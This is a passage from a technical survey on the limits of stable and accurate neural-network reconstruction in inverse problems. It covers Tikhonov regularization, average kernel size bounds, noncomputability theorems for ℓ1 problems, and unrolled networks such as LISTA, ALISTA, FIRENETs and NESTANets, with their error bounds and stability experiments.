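At one extreme, the pseudoinverse has ε = 0 but magnifies some noise vectors by 1/σ. At the other, a map that always returns the average image of the class is stable at every noise level, but its ε is as large as the distance from that average to the image farthest from it.

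Tikhonov regularization, a classical method that minimizes ‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖x‖₂² in its simplest form, moves between the two as λ grows. In a direction with singular value σ, it multiplies the noise by σ/(σ² + λ) and keeps a share σ²/(σ² + λ) of the signal. For σ = 0.01:

| λ | Noise multiplied by | Share of the signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
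| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99% |

In each row, the share of detail kept is σ times the noise factor. A method that does not amplify noise in this direction must discard about 99% of the detail there. A learned method can do better only by using knowledge about which images occur.

The requirement C < 1 is so strict that no exact map for the 1-sparse signals of the three-column example counts as stable, since all of them have C ≥ 1.62. The formula with σ also assumes that every possible image belongs to the class. Tikhonov regularization then has infinite ε for any λ > 0, because it shrinks every image in proportion to its size, so the formula gives no information about it. For a realistic class, one must use the first inequality, which applies only to noise vectors that connect two realistic images, and, as with MRI, nobody can list these vectors.

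Evangelista and colleagues propose two ways to make networks more stable. One trains the network to reproduce Tikhonov reconstructions instead of the true images, so training needs no true images. The other runs a few iterations of a Tikhonov solver on the data before the network. For this combination, C is at most the stability constant of the solver steps times the local Lipschitz constant of the network, so it is small only if the network does not cancel the stability gained from the solver. The solver steps can also discard information. If they map the data of two images to the same result, ε is at least half the distance between the two images, whatever network follows.

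They report that both ideas help with noisy data in deblurring experiments. They also prove that a network inherits a map's stability if it approximates the map closely enough for every signal and every permitted noise vector. Training controls only the average difference between the network and the map, so closeness in every case needs a separate proof.

### The average kernel size

The limits described so far concern the worst signal or the worst noise. In *Average Kernel Sizes*, Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on the average error, the quantity reported in benchmarks, and showed how to compute that limit before designing a network.

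For each of K measurement vectors y, the method samples the feasible set of y by collecting several signals from the class, each of which could have produced y with some permitted noise. The average kernel size is the average distance between different signals in the same feasible set. For root-mean-square errors, it is the square root of the average squared distance. By the theorem, any map has an average error on these samples of at least half the average kernel size, and the best map has an average error of at most the full average kernel size.

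For two signals in one feasible set, the lower limit again follows from the triangle inequality. In the three-column example, the samples (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have an average kernel size of √3. The lower limit is half of that, √3/2, and the midpoint attains it. The inequality holds without assumptions about continuity or how the samples arose.

With many samples per feasible set, the best output for each y is the mean of its feasible signals. For Euclidean distances, the root-mean-square error of this mean is close to the average kernel size divided by √2, so the true minimum is about 41% above the stated lower limit on root-mean-square error.

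The first application was fluorescence microscopy, where the task is to locate a single glowing molecule from a noisy, pixelated image. The molecule's position, its brightness and the background light are unknown, and different combinations can produce the same image. Gottschling and colleagues simulated four set-ups with increasing background light and decreasing brightness. For each, they took 25 measured images and drew 1,501 feasible signals per image with a Markov chain, a standard random sampling method. The errors below are root-mean-square errors of the horizontal position over all these samples, in nanometres.

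| Set-up | Lower limit | Mean of the feasible signals | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (best) | 1.86 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| A2 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 5.81 |
| A3 | 4.45 | 6.30 | 8.15 |
| A4 (worst) | 8.23 | 11.64 | 16.68 |

The mean is 1.41 times the lower limit in every row, as expected from the calculation. No estimator could improve on it for these samples, so the gap in the table is due to a loose bound. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the position that makes the measured image most probable, could still improve by roughly a quarter to a third. The Cramér–Rao bound, the usual limit in this field, applies only to estimators that are right on average, an assumption that the average kernel size does not need.

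The second application was four-fold super-resolution of satellite images, a linear problem in which A averages neighbouring pixels into coarser ones. They used a faster formula for this problem. Any image x is the sum of a part in the null space of A and a part perpendicular to it, and reversing the sign of the null-space part gives a reflected image with the same measurements. If the reflected image also belongs to the class, any method's average error over the pair is at least the length of the null-space part. Computing this bound requires one projection per image and no search for other feasible signals.

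On 119 images, the computed limit was 144.92 in the units of the data. On the data set enlarged with further feasible images, the root-mean-square errors were 161.43 for bicubic interpolation, 168.72 for bilinear interpolation and 184.07 for a diffusion model. The paper's table labels the limit as half the symmetric kernel size, although the theorem uses the whole. The label is probably a mistake, because doubling 144.92 would give a limit above all three measured errors.

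The result assumes that reflected images are realistic, and the evidence for that is a visual comparison. If real scenes never look like their reflections, a network trained on real scenes could have an error below 144.92 on them without contradicting the theorem. The diffusion model's error rose from 165.87 on the original 119 images to 184.07 on the enlarged set, while the errors of the two interpolation methods changed by no more than 1. This gives some reason for caution, because it is what one would expect if the added images differ from those the model learned from.

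For other problems, the main difficulty is obtaining the feasible signals. The inequality holds exactly for the samples in hand, but extending it to the whole class requires many independent random samples. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, if the averaged distance can be at most 1, about 4,800 measurement vectors with 11,600 feasible signals each are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 99% probability. For MRI, the signals for each measurement vector would all have to be realistic knee images that fit the same undersampled scan. A generative model could supply candidates, and the computed limit would then apply to the images that the model produces.

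## Stable networks that exist but cannot be computed

The limits in the previous section apply to any reconstruction map, however it is obtained. Training adds another difficulty, because a good map may exist even though no procedure is guaranteed to find it. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as one likes, so if a problem has a stable solution map, some network solves it stably. These theorems give no method for computing that network's weights. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that for some classes of problems no algorithm can reliably compute them.

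The theorem covers three ℓ1 problems that the networks have to solve. The first is the ℓ1-minimization program from the classical proof, with noise level η. The other two are versions of the lasso, which minimize λ‖x‖₁ plus either ‖Ax − y‖₂² or ‖Ax − y‖₂. In the slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook explains that the solution maps of these problems are well understood and widely used, so the result does not come from choosing an unusual target.

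### The theorem on K, K−1 and K−2 digits

An instance of the problem consists of a matrix A and a finite list S of measurement vectors. The algorithm does not receive either exactly, since a matrix such as a cosine transform has irrational entries. For every n, it can request rational approximations Aₙ and yₙ with an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. It also receives a training label, which is a vector within 2⁻ⁿ of a minimizer for the approximate data Aₙ and yₙ. The algorithm must work for every valid sequence of approximations.

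For each instance, some network maps every y in S to an exact minimizer. This is the easy part, because the network only has to take the right values at finitely many points. Say that a network has K correct digits at y if its output is within a Euclidean distance of 10^(−K) of some minimizer. The main theorem fixes λ in (0, 1] or η in (0, 1/2], dimensions m < N, an integer K > 2 and a number L of training data. It states that there is a class of instances, with all the relevant condition numbers at most 1, for which the following hold together:

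- **K digits:** No algorithm can turn every training set from the class into a network with K correct digits, even at a single y in S. No randomized algorithm can do it with probability at least p on every training set, for any p > 1/2.
- **K−1 digits:** Some algorithm achieves this at every y in S, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough. Take any randomized algorithm, any limit M and any p below (N − m)/(N − m + 1). For some training set, the algorithm misses K−1 digits or needs more than M training data with probability greater than p.
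- **K−2 digits:** Some algorithm achieves this at every y in S from only L training data, and L can be 1.

With the dimensions of the knee images, the failure probability in the second case can exceed 99.99%.

"Training data" here means a finite list S of vectors, each with an endless sequence of increasingly accurate approximations. In the proof, S contains a single measurement vector, so more data only provides a more accurate approximation of the same example. The theorem therefore does not show how many patients' scans a training set should include.

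### A small change that switches the minimizer

The longer preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021), contains the full proof. Two unknowns and one measurement are enough to show the idea. Let A = (1, 1 − t) and y = 1, and consider

minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + (1 − t)x₂ = 1.

The minimizer satisfies the constraint using only the unknown with the larger coefficient. If t is positive, the minimizer is (1, 0). If t is negative, it is (0, 1/(1 − t)), which is close to (0, 1) for small t. At t = 0 the coefficients are equal, and every vector (u, 1 − u) with u between 0 and 1 is a minimizer. Moving t from 0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the matrix but moves the minimizer by about 1.41.

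Now suppose that some algorithm always produces a network whose output is within 0.7 of a minimizer.

1. Run the algorithm on the tied matrix (1, 1), and answer every request with (1, 1) itself. The label can always be (1, 0), which is a minimizer for this matrix.
2. The algorithm must stop after finitely many requests. Suppose that the most precise one was for n = 50.
3. The matrices with t = 2⁻⁵⁰ and t = −2⁻⁵⁰ are both within 2⁻⁵⁰ of (1, 1), so the same answers are valid for them. The algorithm therefore returns the same network for both.
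4. The minimizers for these two matrices are 1.41 apart, so no output is within 0.7 of both. The network is wrong for at least one of them.

This is the midpoint argument from the previous section, applied to uncertainty about A instead of noise in y. Faster computers do not help, because the algorithm lacks information. Colbrook and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer can solve.

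Randomization helps only a little. A given sequence of coin flips produces the same network for both matrices, so it succeeds for at most one of them. The two success probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2, apart from an arbitrarily small allowance for runs that read still more digits. If N coefficients are nearly equal, there are N candidates, and the success probability for at least one of them is at most about 1/N, which explains the fraction in the second case.

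To cover all three cases, the proof combines two families of matrices. Multiplying A by a large factor shrinks the minimizers and the distances between them, so these distances can be chosen freely. In the first family, which includes ties, the candidates are between 2 · 10^(−K) and 3 · 10^(−K) apart, and K correct digits are impossible. In the second, the candidates are ten times further apart, but there are no ties, so an algorithm that keeps requesting digits of the coefficients will eventually identify the largest one. There is no way to tell in advance how many digits this will take. For K−2 correct digits, the algorithm can pick any candidate because all of them are close enough.

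All the minimizers in this construction have length below 10^(2−K), so a network that returns zero for every input already has K−2 correct digits. But on the first family, no algorithm can guarantee an error below about half the minimizer's length, because it cannot determine which coordinate should be nonzero.

Such a class is well-conditioned despite the jump between minimizers, because the condition number of the solution map measures how far the nearest solution moves under an infinitesimal change of the input. At the tie, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are solutions, so each nearby matrix has a minimizer close to one of them. Away from the tie, an infinitesimal change does not switch the minimizer.

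### The numerical illustration

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the first case with 8,000 training examples, each with a 6-sparse minimizer, and 19 × 20 matrices built from a cosine transform. They trained LISTA, an unrolled network that copies iterative soft-thresholding, and also tested FIRENETs, the provably stable networks introduced in the same paper. Both received an approximate matrix Aₙ with an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and the researchers compared their outputs with the minimizer for the true A.

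| K | Error allowed for K digits | LISTA | FIRENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks reached K−1 digits but not K. Increasing n from 10 to 30 made the matrix about a million times more precise but changed the errors by at most about 0.01%.

The set-up made this outcome unavoidable. Every Aₙ was on the other side of the tie from A, so the training labels were minimizers of the wrong kind. The two kinds are 3 · 10^(−K) apart, which is exactly LISTA's error, so LISTA had learned its training task almost perfectly. The experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in training.

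### What the theorem covers

In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (2022), a summary of the work, Colbrook and colleagues write that there are cases where stable and accurate AI exists but "can never be trained by any algorithm". Read literally, this is stronger than the theorem, which is that no single algorithm works for every instance in the class. Each algorithm fails on some instances, but these may differ from one algorithm to the next. For any single instance, a program that ignores its input and prints the right network works. A given training run on a given scanner's matrix may also succeed.

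The theorem also depends on the choice of labels. If the labels approximated a minimizer for the true A, an algorithm could read that minimizer from them to any precision it needed and build a network that returns it. The theorem excludes this by tying the labels to the approximate matrices instead. In supervised training for MRI, the labels are images from full scans, which do not jump when an entry of A is rounded.

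Even if one could compute the networks in the proof, they would be of little use for recovery. With A = (1, 1 − t), the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1/(1 − t)) have the same measurement, so no map can recover both. Every matrix in the constructed class has this defect, so none satisfies the robust null space property, even for 1-sparse signals.

The theorem also does not explain why a trained network reacts strongly to noise. In the proof, a constant network works for each instance, and its output does not change with y at all. The discontinuity is in the map from A to the network. Colbrook and colleagues say the result sheds light on why deep learning produces unstable networks, but linking this discontinuity to instability in y requires a separate argument.

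The paper connects its theorem with the 18th problem on Stephen Smale's list of mathematical problems for the 21st century: "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" The theorem answers a small and precise part of that question. It gives a task with a well-defined answer that no algorithm, learned or not, can reliably compute from approximate data.

### The same barrier for ℓ1-minimization

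Since the target is an ℓ1 minimizer, the same limits apply to classical solvers. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a matching theorem for linear programming, ℓ1-minimization and the lasso. For suitable classes of inputs, again no algorithm can compute K correct digits, while computing K−1 digits is possible but can take arbitrarily long, and computing K−2 digits takes polynomial time. Smale's original problem asks for a polynomial-time algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, and the extended version gives the algorithm only approximate inputs.

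They tested MATLAB's linear-programming solver on the two-variable example above, with nonnegative unknowns and t > 0. The default method found the minimizer (1, 0) for t down to 2⁻²⁴. For t = 2⁻²⁶ and below, its error was 1.4, but it still reported success. The computer can store 1 − 2⁻²⁶ exactly, so the error here comes from the solver's tolerances rather than from rounding the input. The wrong vector (0, 1/(1 − t)) has an objective value only about t above the minimum, so a solver that checks objective values will accept it.

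Stricter settings can make the computation very slow, even for a lasso problem with two unknowns. With the tolerance at machine precision and a practically unlimited number of iterations, MATLAB took 23 minutes to find the minimizer when the parameter separating the matrix's two columns was 2⁻¹⁵. When the parameter was 2⁻²⁰, MATLAB had produced nothing after 12 hours.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a solver's output has K correct digits. For some classes, this is true even if the algorithm has access to a vector closer than 10^(−K) to a true minimizer.

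These are worst-case statements, and they may matter little for particular inputs. For example, Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, relied on more than 50,000 linear programs with approximate data. The general decision problem behind them is undecidable, but the programs in the proof were all quick to solve.

For compressed sensing there is a more reassuring theorem. Suppose that A has the robust null space property with constants ρ and τ, and that the signals are s-sparse. Under some further conditions on the constants and dimensions, Bastounis and colleagues show that the best accuracy to which an algorithm can compute the minimizer is between

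η/2 and 16τη/(1 − ρ).

Above the upper value, polynomial time is enough. When η = 0, an algorithm can compute the minimizer to any accuracy in polynomial time.

The minimizer can still jump when η is positive, but it stays within C · η of the true signal, so the jumps are at most a constant times η. The robust-recovery bound already allows an error of that order, so an algorithm that misses the exact minimizer by a multiple of η still satisfies such a bound, with a larger constant. The property that makes recovery possible therefore also keeps the barrier from mattering in practice, both for classical solvers and for networks that imitate them.

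### Generalized hardness of approximation

Computer scientists have long known of discrete problems for which, if P ≠ NP, an efficient algorithm can approximate the solution to within any error above a sharp threshold but not below it. Gazdag and Hansen (2022), in *Generalised hardness of approximation and the SCI hierarchy*, study a version in which no amount of computing power can get the error below the threshold, typically regardless of whether P equals NP. They prove that this can occur for any nonzero underdetermined linear problem, so that optimal networks exist but an algorithm can compute them only to a certain accuracy. In other cases a stable optimal network exists, but every attempt to compute it more accurately than the threshold yields an unstable one. That result comes closer to explaining instability than the 2022 theorem does.

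Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, apply the idea to a simple model of training, the diagonal linear network. Training this network tends to produce solutions with a small ℓ1 norm. The constant in their error bound depends on A and can be arbitrarily large, and they prove that this is unavoidable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, study the corresponding question for classifiers, which can be unstable after training even though stable networks exist.

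According to *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025), suitable classes of lasso problems can have their threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. This is consistent with the proof above, where rescaling the matrix moves the threshold. The paper also announces a forthcoming extension to the non-convex problems that arise in computing networks.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) finds that the barriers for classification and network training disappear, or can be partly overcome, when computers work with a fixed, finite set of numbers. An algorithm can read such inputs exactly, so the argument about ever finer approximations no longer applies. But quantization does not remove the jump. If the true coefficients lie between two permitted values, rounding can put the matrix on the wrong side of a tie, and the algorithm will then compute the exact solution for the rounded matrix instead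 of the true one.

*Why ReLU?* (2026) instead restricts the weights to rational numbers of limited length and studies how hard it is to fit the training data. For shallow networks, this problem is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The usual version, with real-valued weights, is not known to be in NP. For deep networks, the difficulty depends on the activation function. These results concern training time on exact data, so they neither contradict the theorem of Colbrook and colleagues nor follow from it.

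## Networks built from algorithms with known error bounds

The classical proof fails for a trained network mainly because nothing limits the excess norm, the amount by which the ℓ1 norm of the output exceeds that of the true signal. An algorithm that approximately solves the ℓ1 problem limits this excess, because its output has nearly the smallest ℓ1 norm of all vectors that fit the data. Unrolling a fixed number of its steps gives a network with the same output and therefore the same error bound. If training then changes the weights, the bound may no longer hold.

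### One step of soft thresholding as a layer

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes ½‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁. From the current estimate xₖ it computes

xₖ₊₁ = shrink_θ(xₖ + t · Aᵀ(y − Axₖ)).

The step size t is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, and the threshold is θ = tλ. The function shrink_θ moves every entry towards zero by θ and sets entries smaller than θ to zero. Multiplying out the bracket gives

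xₖ₊₁ = shrink_θ(W₂xₖ + W₁y), with W₁ = tAᵀ and W₂ = I − tAᵀA.

This is a network layer with a linear map W₂, a bias W₁y that depends on the measurements, and a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Two ReLUs per entry are enough to compute the shrinkage.

For the three-column matrix, t = 1/3, so λ = 0.3 gives θ = 0.1. If the algorithm starts from zero with y = (1, 1), the noise-free measurements of (0, 0, 1), its first step gives (0.23, 0.23, 0.57). The two false entries then shrink by 0.033 per step and disappear by the eighth step. The estimate converges to (0, 0, 0.85), with the remaining error of 0.15 due to the penalty. With λ = 0.03 the final error is only 0.015, but the false entries take 98 steps to disappear. With a fixed threshold, greater accuracy therefore requires more steps.

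### Learned ISTA

Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA (LISTA) in 2010. It keeps the form of the layer but learns W₁, W₂ and θ from examples, usually with separate values for each of 10 to 20 layers. On signals like those in the training set, LISTA typically reaches a given accuracy in a tenth to a hundredth of the iterations ISTA needs. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) explains that the original task was sparse coding, which has no true x to use as a target, so the network learned to reproduce a classical solver's output.

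Once W₁ and W₂ are arbitrary matrices, the layers no longer minimize a specific objective, and the convergence theory of ISTA doesn't apply. In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved necessary conditions on the weights and thresholds for convergence. Suppose the matrices W₂ stay bounded and, without noise, the layer outputs converge uniformly to the true signal for all s-sparse signals with entries of size at most B, where s is at least 2. Then W₂ must approach I − W₁A, and the thresholds must approach zero.

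The main idea of the proof is short. After many layers, the true signal x₀ must pass through a layer almost unchanged. On the positions where x₀ is nonzero, this means that approximately

(I − W₂ − W₁A)x₀ = −θ · sign(x₀).

Replacing x₀ by 2x₀ doubles the left side but not the right, so both sides must be close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore built the relation into the network, whose layers become

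xₖ₊₁ = shrink_θₖ(xₖ + Wₖᵀ(y − Axₖ)).

This is ISTA with a learned matrix Wₖ in place of tA and a learned threshold in each layer. In the paper's tests, with 16 layers and 250 Gaussian measurements of 500 unknowns, this cuts the number of learned values from 6.0 million to 2.0 million without reducing the final accuracy.

### The error bound for LISTA

Chen and colleagues then proved that suitable weights exist. Let the columns aⱼ of A be scaled to length 1. Among matrices whose columns satisfy wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1, let W be one that minimizes the largest overlap |wᵢᵀaⱼ| between different columns (i ≠ j). This minimum, μ, is called the generalized coherence of A. Let ν be an upper bound on |wᵢᵀe|, the effect of the noise on any entry, and let Eₖ be an upper bound on the ℓ1 error after k layers for all signals in the class.

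Suppose that the estimate xₖ is zero wherever the signal is zero. At such a position, the number that enters the shrinkage has size at most μEₖ + ν. With the threshold θₖ = μEₖ + ν, the next estimate is zero there too, so false entries never appear. At a position where the signal is nonzero, the condition wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1 cancels the current error in that entry. What remains is the overlap with the errors in the other entries, the noise and the shrinkage itself. Adding these up over at most s positions gives

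Eₖ₊₁ = μ(2s − 1)Eₖ + 2sν.

Write q for μ(2s − 1). The zero vector, from which the network starts, has an error of at most sB, so after K layers

‖x_K − x₀‖₂ ≤ sB · q^K + 2sν/(1 − q).

The first term shrinks exponentially with depth if q < 1, which means s < (1 + 1/μ)/2. The second is proportional to the noise. Like the classical bound, this one holds for every signal in the class and every permitted noise vector, with the same weights throughout. Chen and colleagues limit the noise by its ℓ1 norm, which can be √m times its Euclidean length. The same proof works with the Euclidean noise level η if ν equals η times the length of the longest column of W.

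For the three-column matrix, scaling the last column to length 1 gives μ = 0.707, and W = A attains this value. For 1-sparse signals, q is also 0.707. If the true signal in the rescaled problem is (0, 0, 1) and B = 1, the layers produce 0.29, 0.5, 0.65 and so on in the third position and zeros elsewhere. The error halves every two layers and falls below 0.001 after 20 layers. Because the thresholds decrease, the network avoids the compromise required by ISTA's fixed threshold.

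For larger matrices, the condition on s is very restrictive. WᵀA has rank at most m but ones along its diagonal, so μ must be at least √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))). This minimum is 0.045 in the tests of Chen and colleagues, so the theorem covers signals with at most 11 nonzero entries. Their test signals had 50 on average, for which q would be at least 4.4 and the bound would grow with every layer. But the networks converged exponentially in the noise-free tests, so the theorem's bound is far too loose to explain the results.

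For a matrix with the dimensions of the knee images, the limit is about 70 nonzero entries, as with ordinary coherence. Even with half that many and the best conceivable coherence, the Euclidean version of the error bound is 142η, compared with 8.47η in the earlier restricted isometry example. The theorem also assumes exact sparsity, with no error term for approximately sparse signals.

### Conditions that training leaves unchecked

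The theorem shows that good weights exist, but training minimizes an average error and may find different weights. Scarlett and colleagues say such results justify the architecture but not the training procedure.

The proof requires the matrices to have low coherence with A and the thresholds to be large enough to suppress every false entry, but training does not guarantee either condition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that learned thresholds may be too small, and add that the false entries are small in practice. A lower threshold may well reduce the average error, because it shrinks the correct entries less, while giving a few signals false entries that the proof rules out.

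One can check both conditions after training, using the steps of the proof. Start with E₀ = sB. For each layer, compute the largest overlap μₖ between different columns of Wₖ and A, and the corresponding noise limit νₖ. Then test whether θₖ ≥ μₖEₖ + νₖ. If so, the next error limit is

Eₖ₊₁ = μₖ(s − 1)Eₖ + s(θₖ + νₖ),

assuming wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1. A deviation from 1 would add another term. If every layer passes, the last value is a certificate for that particular trained network, and computing it takes little more than one matrix product per layer. But a pass is likely only for very sparse signals. A failure would not show that the network is unstable, since the inequalities allow all the overlaps to add up in the worst possible way.

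### ALISTA

If the proof specifies a good W that depends only on A, there may be no need to learn it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, compute a single matrix W in advance by minimizing the sum of the squared entries of WᵀA, subject to wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1. Each layer is then

xₖ₊₁ = shrink_θₖ(xₖ + γₖWᵀ(y − Axₖ)),

and training sets only the step size γₖ and the threshold θₖ. A network with 16 layers has 32 learned numbers. Training took 6 minutes instead of about 1.5 hours for a version with learned matrices, and at 16 layers ALISTA had the lowest error of the four learned networks in the noise-free test.

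The theorem of Liu and colleagues has the same sparsity condition, s < (1 + 1/μ)/2, and the error again shrinks exponentially with depth. It permits any step size between 0 and 2/(1 + q), with the fastest guaranteed convergence at γₖ = 1. It assumes no noise, although the proof of Chen and colleagues covers noise when the step sizes are 1. The thresholds must still exceed a limit that depends on the largest error in the class. Liu and colleagues estimated this largest error from 1,000 test signals and found that the learned thresholds followed the predicted pattern, but some small false entries appeared.

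The error also has a proven lower limit. For randomly drawn sparse signals, with high probability, no choice of weights that avoids false entries can make the error shrink faster than exponentially with depth. This limit also applies to the learned matrices, so learning them can improve the rate but not the type of convergence.

In these tests the nonzero entries were at random positions, so there was probably little for a learned matrix to exploit beyond sparsity. ALISTA's good results here are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on images, whose coefficients have much more structure. The computed matrix is also not always a good choice. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reports that ALISTA fails in the paper's set-up, and instead learns only the step sizes of ordinary ISTA. For single-coil Fourier measurements of an image with few nonzero pixels, the optimal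 W is A up to scaling, so ALISTA becomes ISTA with learned step sizes and thresholds. *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026) uses such a network, with two learned numbers per layer, for imaging with radio waves.

ALISTA's learned step sizes and thresholds, even when there are only 32 of them, can fit the average signal at the expense of others. Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020) note in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* that these parameters are often suboptimal for individual signals, and they add a recurrent network that chooses them for each signal. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) also adapts them to each signal, but uses formulas that leave three numbers to tune.

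ALISTA also performs poorly when A contains errors. Liu and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.02 or 0.03 to the entries of A, which had a standard deviation of about 0.063. Even when its training data included such errors, ALISTA did worse than an untrained classical solver. A variant that recomputes W for each perturbed matrix did better than the classical solver.

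### Weights computed entirely from A

An algorithm constructs FIRENETs and NESTANets from the measurement matrix A, the sparsity model and a few parameters, so none of their weights are learned. The FIRENETs of Colbrook and colleagues unroll a primal-dual method for the square-root version of the lasso. *NESTANets* (Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock, 2022) unrolls NESTA, an accelerated gradient method for the ℓ1 program in the classical proof. The error bounds for both networks rely on the robust null space property, so they can cover signals with many more nonzero entries than bounds based on coherence.

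NESTA first replaces the ℓ1 norm with a smooth approximation, because the absolute value has a corner at zero. Within a distance κ of zero, a parabola takes its place. Each iteration then takes gradient steps on the smoothed norm and projects the results onto the set of vectors that satisfy ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η. Suppose the starting vector is at most a distance D from the true signal. After n iterations, the excess norm of the output is at most

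2D²/(κn²) + Nκ/2.

The first term is the remaining optimization error, and the second is the cost of smoothing. The projection also ensures that the measurements of the error vector have length at most 2η. These are the two quantities that the inequality for arbitrary reconstruction maps requires. Its Euclidean version gives

‖xₙ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ζ + (c/√s) · (2D²/(κn²) + Nκ/2), where c = (1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ).

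Here ζ is exactly the classical bound for the true minimizer. The network inherits this bound and adds a term for stopping early.

### Restarting and depth

With a fixed κ, the added term does not go to zero. Lowering κ shrinks the smoothing error but slows convergence. With the best fixed κ, reducing the added term to ε from a starting error of 1 takes about 2c√(N/s)/ε iterations.

A restart scheme avoids this by running NESTA several times, starting each run from the previous output with a smaller κ. Suppose the error is at most D at the start of a run, and choose a reduction factor r below 1. Setting κ = r√s · D/(cN) makes the smoothing term equal to rD/2. With n = 2c√(N/s)/r iterations, the optimization term is also rD/2. The error after the run is therefore at most

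rD + ζ.

The number of iterations per run does not depend on D, so every run reduces the error by the same factor until ζ dominates. For r = 1/4, ζ = 0.01 and a starting error of 1, the error bounds after successive runs are 0.26, 0.075, 0.029 and 0.017, approaching ζ/(1 − r) = 0.0133. Reducing the added term to about 0.001 takes five runs, or 40c√(N/s) iterations in total, compared with 2,000c√(N/s) without restarts.

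Each iteration becomes five layers. The theorem of Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock states that, for signals of length at most 1 with σₛ(x₀)/√s + η ≤ χ, a network made from k runs has an error of at most

c₁ · χ + rᵏ.

The value of k needed to make rᵏ as small as χ grows only like log(1/χ), but the total depth is also proportional to √(N/s). For images the size of the knee images, with s = 1,000 and ρ = 1/2, one run with r = 1/4 needs 365 iterations, and five runs make about 9,100 layers. By comparison, trained unrolled networks for MRI often have around ten blocks.

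The final constants are close to the classical ones. For ρ = 1/2 and τ = √2, the exact minimizer has a noise constant of 19.8, and the network with r = 1/4 has 26.4 after many runs. The layers are unusual because their activation functions include squaring and square roots, and their biases depend on y. A NESTANet is essentially a classical solver written as a neural network, so standard software can run it on graphics processors and compute the derivatives needed to search for worst-case noise.

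The construction also requires AA* to be a multiple of the identity, where A* is the conjugate transpose of A. Single-coil MRI satisfies this if the scan measures no frequency twice. With several coils, the measurements can outnumber the pixels, and then AA* is not even invertible.

### The theorem for FIRENETs

Colbrook and colleagues prove a more concrete result for Fourier measurements and Haar wavelets. The signal class is sparsity in levels, with limits s₁, …, sᵣ for the r scales. Suppose the scan samples frequencies at random with a prescribed density, and the number of measurements is at least of order (s₁ + … + sᵣ) times a logarithmic factor. Then, with high probability, A has the null space property for this class with constants ρ = 1/2 and τ = √2. In that case, an algorithm constructs a network with depth of order log(1/δ) and width at most 2(N + m). The network's error is of order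 δ for images of length at most 1 when the noise level and the distance from the class are both at most δ.

A has the null space property, so the barrier to computing accurate networks does not prevent this. Colbrook and colleagues also bound the effect of evaluating the layers inexactly and find that the resulting errors accumulate slowly.

Verifying the null space property for a particular mask is as hard as in the classical theory. Colbrook and colleagues suggest a grid search when ρ and τ are unknown. The search can find good settings if the property holds, but it does not verify that the property holds.

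### Stability experiments

To test the convergence theory, Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock reconstructed an almost piecewise constant test image from 15% of its Fourier coefficients. They used 15 runs of 33 iterations and added random noise of a fixed length η, between 0.0001 and 1. The error fell exponentially and levelled off at about η. This corresponds to an error constant near 1, far smaller than the proved constants, although random noise is much less demanding than worst-case noise.

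They then searched for worst-case noise on a brain image with 25% sampling. The network used 170 iterations, or roughly 850 layers, and assumed a noise level of 0.01. They ran 400 searches for each perturbation length (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), with 150 steps of gradient ascent per search. The reconstruction remained stable, with only minor artifacts along edges even at the largest perturbation, which was a thousand times the assumed noise level. The theorem covers only the smallest perturbation, so the evidence for the other three comes from a search that may have missed more damaging perturbations.

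The tested networks also differ from those in the theorem. The proof sets κ from an upper limit on the final error, and that limit depends on unknown constants. In their experiments, Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock instead set the limit to 10⁻⁹, far below the actual error, and chose other settings by trial and error. They found that this worked well, but the tests support the method more than the exact statement of the theorem.

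Colbrook and colleagues compared a FIRENET with AUTOMAP at 60% sampling. Three perturbations of increasing size completely deformed AUTOMAP's output. For the FIRENET, the researchers searched for new perturbations at least as large, and put considerably more effort into tuning the search than they had for AUTOMAP. These perturbations caused errors of at most the same order as the perturbations themselves.

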